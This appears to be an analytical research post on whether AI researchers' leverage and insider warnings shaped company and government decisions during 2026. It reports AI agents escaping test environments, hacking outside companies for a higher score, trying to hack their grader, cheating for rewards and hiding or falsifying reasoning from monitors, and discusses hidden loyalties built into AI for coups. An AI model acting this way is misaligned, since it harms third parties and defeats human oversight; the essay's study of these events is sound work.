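Lovely argued in May 2026 that AI workers' power was near its peak. Researchers at leading companies are very hard to replace, and without legislation their labour is one of the few things that can limit what the companies do. But they are working to automate AI research, and if they succeed, their leverage will disappear first and everyone else's later. He urges them to use their leverage while they have it, for example against military contracts.

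Lovely does not expect employees to turn their companies away from automation, because automation is what the companies want most. Employees may win a dispute over a contract, but to keep the leverage to win later disputes, they would also need to win the one over automation.

Some evidence suggests that most tech workers' leverage peaked several years ago. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), the organisers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine date the decline to about 2022, when interest rates rose and employers became more hostile to activism. They also think tech workers often misjudge where their leverage lies. Software staff at The New York Times held a well-organised strike on Election Day but failed to disrupt operations. A website can run for days without the people who built it, and a cluster of AI agents might too. Researchers at frontier AI companies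 are a special case, however, since companies were still offering some of them very large pay packages long after 2022.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend the argument to AI-enabled coups in whole countries. In the past, anyone who seized power needed many helpers, each of whom could refuse. Advanced AI could replace soldiers, officials and planners, so a small group might seize power without them. A leader could deploy AI systems loyal only to that leader, someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that other people trusted, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

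Technology has also moved power in the other direction. According to *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Davidson, industrial countries needed educated citizens to run their new machines, which helped democracy grow. Governments that no longer need their citizens' work would have less reason to listen to them.

AI companies' employees are well placed to notice a hidden loyalty during training. If each person who could notice has a 5% chance of speaking up, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is over 99% with 100 people but only 40% with ten. By reducing the number of people who could notice, automation can make whistleblowing less likely even if each person is just as willing to speak up.

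The danger depends on AI systems obeying whoever controls them. Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, much as the marines in Manila in 1986 chose to stop in front of the crowd. Davidson and his co-authors recommend such training, along with audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems. These measures would restore part of the check that human helpers provide, but they would do little for an employee who objects to the race between AI companies, because training a more powerful model is usually legal.

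### Who would still be needed

The few people a company still needs may become more powerful. Suppose 20 people direct all of a company's AI agents and at least 15 must stay for the work to continue. Any six of them can stop it by leaving, and six people can reach an agreement in one conversation, without a petition or a union.

Selectorate theory explains why executives might not worry about depending on fewer researchers. A $1 billion retention fund could give 2,000 researchers $500,000 each, or 20 researchers $50 million each. Executives can also choose whom to keep. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, leaders prefer supporters who like them personally, because a challenger finds those people harder to win over. An executive choosing 20 people to run an automated laboratory would probably prefer those who had not signed a protest letter. The remaining employees would have the most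 leverage if the company had not foreseen that it would depend on them.

AI research also needs chips, buildings and electricity, which people still have to make and maintain. Jacobin's *Workers have a secret weapon against the AI build-out* (2026) points to the workers who make gas turbines, because many new data centres need turbines for power. Three manufacturers make most of the world's large turbines, so a long strike could delay several AI companies at once. A walkout at one AI company cannot slow the race in this way. In Tadepalli's formula, progress would be about 12% slower if every company had a quarter less computing power for research than it planned.

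Data centres that already have power would keep running during a strike by turbine workers. These workers have no particular reason to share AI researchers' fears, so they would be more likely to strike over wages. An employer with a full order book could afford to settle.

Staff can also use their influence on legislators while it lasts. A law that gives outside inspectors access to training records would still apply after the company had replaced the researchers who lobbied for it. Britain's Trades Union Congress argues more broadly that workers have temporary leverage because business and government need them to accept AI, both at work and as voters. Workers can still vote after their employers replace them, but there are too few AI researchers to swing an election, so their influence comes mainly from what they know. Once AI systems do most of the research, legislators will have fewer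 people with that knowledge to consult.

### When leverage should fall

If the theory is right, employees should win fewer major concessions as AI takes over more of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. On that timetable, employees have perhaps a year in which ignoring their threats to leave would still seriously hurt the company. The extrapolation could easily be wrong, and Lovely expected full automation to take longer than people in the industry were saying.

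Comparing groups within one company, where everyone faces the same managers, would test the prediction better than counting successful protests. Employees whose work AI can do unaided should lose influence before those who still have to supervise the largest training runs. A fall in the number of successful protests would not be enough to confirm the prediction, since Abdalla found in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets It! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* that successes had already become rarer, partly because companies retaliated more and signed contracts that worker pressure could not cancel.

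Company accounts could also help, because in the walkout formula a company that allocates its research budget efficiently spends a share *a* of it on people. If that share falls steadily while research speeds up, human labour is probably becoming less important. If it stays at 40% or 50%, employees have more leverage than the talk of automation suggests.

The prediction would be seriously weakened if AI led most of a company's research and the company still cancelled a major training run because its staff threatened to leave. It would also be weakened if half the researchers at such a company walked out and progress slowed by a third for many months. If AI never leads the research at any company, the prediction will remain untested.

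## Whether insiders' warnings changed decisions

Between July and December 2026, AI companies paused some of their training, senators discussed new laws and six companies signed an accord at the White House. Insiders issued warnings throughout this period, which may have influenced these decisions, but each decision had other possible causes. OpenAI's models had just hacked other companies, the public was turning against data centres, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

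### Attributing a decision to a warning

A warning cannot have influenced a decision made before it, but coming first does not prove that it had any influence. The reasons decision-makers give are some evidence, although people tend to leave out the embarrassing ones. An observer also has to ask what other pressures there were to make the same decision, and whether similar warnings had failed when those pressures were absent.

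Suppose the chance of a decision is *x* with the warning and *y* without it, everything else being equal. If warnings never make the decision less likely, the share of such decisions that needed the warning is

(*x* − *y*)/*x*

If a company pauses training 90% of the time when a serious break-in and staff protests coincide, and 80% of the time after a break-in alone, the protests were necessary in 11% of the pauses where both occurred. Unsuccessful warnings matter so much because nobody can observe *y* directly and they are the nearest substitute for it.

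Two causes may also have much of their effect in combination. Say a company changes its policy 60% of the time after both an incident and a warning, 20% after an incident alone and 10% after a warning alone. Of the changes that follow both, two thirds would not have happened without the warning, and five sixths would not have happened without the incident. These shares add up to 150%, so it makes no sense to divide the credit between the two causes by percentage.

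### The Hugging Face incident and the training pauses

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked outside companies |
| 28 July | Employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist published a warning |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic |
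| 12 September | Dario Amodei called for slower development |
| 14 September | Donald Trump called the danger a hoax |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused its most advanced training until 1 October |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares began trading |
| 24 November | Axios reported disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 30 November | Amodei announced a training delay, and OpenAI's leaders and the British prime minister made proposals |

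The July incident began as a test of hacking ability. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score. Wright describes how they coordinated through a makeshift message board. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the group also tried to hack the system grading it.

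About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Huamani reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training as well. In August, OpenAI announced a further two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

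The incident seems to have been the main cause. The companies said it was, and they had a commercial reason to prevent another break-in, whatever their staff thought.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a 29 September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI thus carried on when it had only warnings, and stopped after an incident. This comparison is imperfect, because the earlier warnings may have concerned different flaws or come from people with little authority. They may also have had a delayed effect, since once the models had misbehaved, executives had better reason to listen to whoever had predicted it.

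OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the pause that began on 20 September to a research model that had gained limited internet access, though the timing, twelve days after Coxon's resignation, could suggest insider influence. The company afterwards cut live internet access from its frontier training and began requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. Again, an incident mostly explains these real policy changes, and resignations add little to the explanation.

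### The September essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for slowing down, and Coxon's resignation was not one of them. The first was that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

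The essay's position was not entirely new. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, and Amodei had signed the July statement. The 3,800-word essay could have been written in four days, but Anthropic had been moving towards this view for at least three months. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing more than its argument.

The essay did contain one decision, a promise by Anthropic to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei's example of such an evaluator was METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident. That ties the commitment to the incident, though staff who had spent months arguing for outside scrutiny may have helped prepare the promise.

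OpenAI's leaders were also considering a slowdown. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Three days later, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Pachocki had already made the argument, and Altman had discussed slowing down with White House officials in July, so the call may not have been a reply to Coxon's posts of the day before.

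One report suggests that staff opinion mattered. 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), a Chinese repost, reported that Altman told employees at an internal meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow development. He was probably responding to a worry among staff. But such a statement is easy to make, and the company went on training.

### Bills in Congress

Coxon got Congress's attention. *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff and included lawmakers who seldom took part in debates about AI. Dozens of members called for urgent action.

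The bills were mostly older than Coxon's resignation, which at most gave them a better audience. Senator Ted Cruz said that he was working on legislation about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. BNN Bloomberg reports that Thune had already spent some time on the bill by late July, so the claim in The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) that the resignation brought the three together can't be right as it stands. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence the week before Coxon resigned, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*.

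The News International makes a stronger argument when it compares Coxon with Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, whose departures Congress had ignored. It attributes the difference to Evan Hubinger's quick confirmation. The summer's break-ins are at least as good an explanation, and Coxon himself wrote that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable.

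Congress paid attention to the warnings but did not turn them into law. Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that the House had only four days in session left before the November elections and that its Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. Their one AI-related bill that month was about data centres. Democrats talked of acting in 2027. The Cruz bill would reportedly let federal regulators require safety tests and stop the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Neither it nor the Sanders–Casar proposal appears to have passed by early December. On 30 November Amodei was still offering an early outline of what frontier AI legislation might contain.

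In 2024 more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the largest models, but he vetoed it. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which protects whistleblowers. The 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had asked for protections of this kind, so insiders can reasonably claim some influence over that part of the law. Anthropic's public support for SB 53 may have mattered more. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the city council's speaker had asked Coxon to testify on 5 October about a package of AI bills.

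### The White House

Semafor reported that Trump had floated further controls on AI in July, after the Hugging Face incident and the employees' statement. By September he was rejecting them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not. Coxon posted only that evening, so Bessent was not responding to him.

Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace appeared on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported that Trump first answered that whoever wins with AI wins. On Monday he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that a conspiracy against AI and data centres pleased only China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that he phoned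 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a podcast interview, and the two agreed there was too much alarmism.

Warnings can therefore make a decision less likely, which contradicts the assumption behind the formula above. Ma (2026) reported that Trump had been at odds with Anthropic since February, when he ordered the government to stop using its models and called the company "woke". An appeal from its chief executive may have turned a question about safety into one about loyalty. Other explanations are that chipmakers and data centre builders had a lot of money at stake, elections were close, and Trump had long opposed regulation. A slowdown also had little support abroad. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy of containment and that European governments said halting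 AI was not an option.

In May, Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI, prompted by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. David Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg telephoned him with objections, and he did not sign it, according to Fortune (2026). They had personal access to Trump and didn't need a petition or an audience of millions, but access doesn't fully explain the outcome, since Musk was on the other side in September and failed. All three callers were asking Trump to do less, which he was already inclined to do.

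The White House did produce an accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. It fits on one page, and Trump called it "morally binding". It recommends outside evaluators, which Amodei had proposed in his essay seventeen days earlier, so the essay may have influenced its wording. Basu treats the accord as a response to the summer's safety failures. Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only a start.

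Amodei's third step, coordination between governments, had a similar result. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Trump rejected the wider cooperation some people had urged.

### The November disputes and the six-week delay

By November some employees were asking for more than evaluators. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that recent models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They were also better at cheating for rewards during training, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Alarmed by this, some staff wanted to stop releasing the best models to the public, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

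The two demands would have very different effects. A company that keeps its best model internal loses sales, but it can still use that model to build the next one. Customers, journalists and rival researchers would know less about what the model could do. The compromise might calm worried employees without slowing development. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

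The same spokesperson mentioned that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Six days later, on 30 November, Amodei gave the details in an essay that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a sequel to September's. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy). Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay.

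If that is true, the cause that best explains the earlier pauses doesn't explain this one, and insiders become a more likely cause. Anthropic's staff were arguing about whether to train at all while the company was deciding to pause training for six weeks, but no source has traced the decision to them. The security half of the explanation doesn't require dissent, because stolen weights would also be a commercial disaster. And Amodei ruled out an incident only as the immediate cause. In September he had named Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and it may still have influenced him in November.

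Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of that time is not lost.

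Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect, and any such forecast is very uncertain. His group also wants a pause in AI research, so it has reason to find small measures inadequate. It is still useful to compare this effect with that of another of Amodei's decisions. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If it continued to do so as AI took over more of the research, the group's model predicts a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and four weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. This shorter wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

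Neither decision touched the other companies. Amodei wants a law for that, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to begin with.

### The other proposals of 30 November

On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only when they can show adequate safeguards. Pachocki suggested measuring that ability by how well a model predicts text. He seems to have changed company policy from the inside without resigning or defying anyone. His influence came from his job, and few of the employees who spoke to Mills held a comparable position. OpenAI has so far not accepted a limit itself.

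Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The companies had been saying this publicly since June, and their disclosures are a more direct source for his fear than any resignation. He put international principles ahead of a British AI bill, so this proposal, too, was not close to becoming law.

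### Ten episodes compared

This section distinguishes four possible results of a warning. Attention means that politicians or much of the public respond. A change of company policy means that a company alters a contract, rule, leader or plan. Law means a binding act of government. Slower development means that dangerous capabilities arrive later across the whole industry than they otherwise would have.

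The table compares these with the six conditions under which a defection seems most likely to change an outcome. "Needed" means that the work depended on the defectors, "Enough" that enough of them withdrew their work in time, and "Scarce" that replacing them would have been harder than giving way. "Ally" means that they had organised outside support, "Plan" that there was a workable alternative, and "Held out" that they resisted threats and offers.

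| Episode | Needed | Enough | Scarce | Ally | Plan | Held out | Attention | Company policy | Law | Slower development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Maven protest, 2018 | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI, 2021 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI staff restore Altman, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
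| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |
| "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | No | No | Unknown | No | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google staff oppose the Pentagon deal, 2026 | Unknown | No | Unknown | No | Partly | Unknown | Yes | No | No | No |
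| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Partly | No | Unknown | Partly | No | Unknown | Yes | Partly | No | Unknown |
| Coxon and his supporters, September 2026 | No | No | No | Partly | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Staff disputes, November 2026 | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | No | Unknown |

Many of these scores are debatable, and someone who did not know the outcomes would have scored some of them differently. In the Pentagon case, the defector was a company, Anthropic, and the leader was the government. Ma reports that Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's models because few companies had permission to work in classified settings, which gives an unusually exact idea of how replaceable Anthropic was.

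Companies clearly changed policy in three episodes, and only one of these, the revolt at OpenAI, met all six conditions. In the other two, the companies lost little by giving up the Maven contract and the exit agreements. This fits the earlier inequality, in which leaders give way when the threatened loss exceeds what they would lose by conceding. The six conditions probably matter much more when a company would lose a lot by conceding, and few demands would make it lose more than stopping a frontier training run.

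The last column, which has seven noes and no yeses, is the easiest to misread. The seven episodes marked "no" were about contracts, leaders and the right to speak, not slowing AI down. Even if they had been independent attempts to slow AI down, a true success rate as high as 35% would still produce seven failures one time in twenty. The three episodes in which insiders did ask for a slowdown, or for the means to carry one out, are all marked "unknown". They share a cause and many of the same people, so they are closer to one case than three.

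### Whether leaders followed the warnings or used them

One reason to think warnings moved the leaders is how much they changed their minds. Amodei wrote in September that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. By December his company had let evaluators in, put off a training run and adopted a waiting period. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work. These steps cost money, and rivals had not promised to match them. Amodei's reasons also depended on what his own staff told him. Executives learn from the people who test models that the models are hiding their reasoning, so even an "incident" reaches them partly as an insider's warning.

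Leaders' wording is weaker evidence of employees' influence than it seems. Amodei's essays took their title phrase from the employees' statement, but Altman said OpenAI had helped shape that statement's language, so the staff's most famous collective demand came partly from management.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Altman said OpenAI would delay its IPO until it could make safety decisions with confidence, while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reported that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of alarmism shortly before Anthropic's own IPO. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of regulatory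 capture over its support for SB 53, as The Decoder describes.

Moreno and Sacks have interests of their own, and AI shares had fallen after the September warnings. Bores's complaint is harder to answer because it concerns what a company did. Wright adds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needed the government's permission to slow down, yet both kept training more powerful models.

A leader can be frightened by a warning and also find it useful, so it may be impossible, even in principle, to separate the two motives. The actions are easier to judge. OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures, and most of its other commitments depend on what competitors or governments do. Anthropic did more unilaterally. I think its delay is better evidence of conviction than anything else a company did that autumn, but a company that wanted to look as cautious as possible while falling only slightly behind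 its competitors might have made the same choice.

Internal records could settle some of this. Sutskever and Murati testified under oath in the lawsuit over OpenAI, and without it outsiders would know far less about why the board dismissed Altman. Nobody has yet questioned Anthropic's executives under oath about November. A cruder test will come in January, when the six weeks run out and Anthropic has to decide whether its alignment and security are good enough to start, with its competitors still training.
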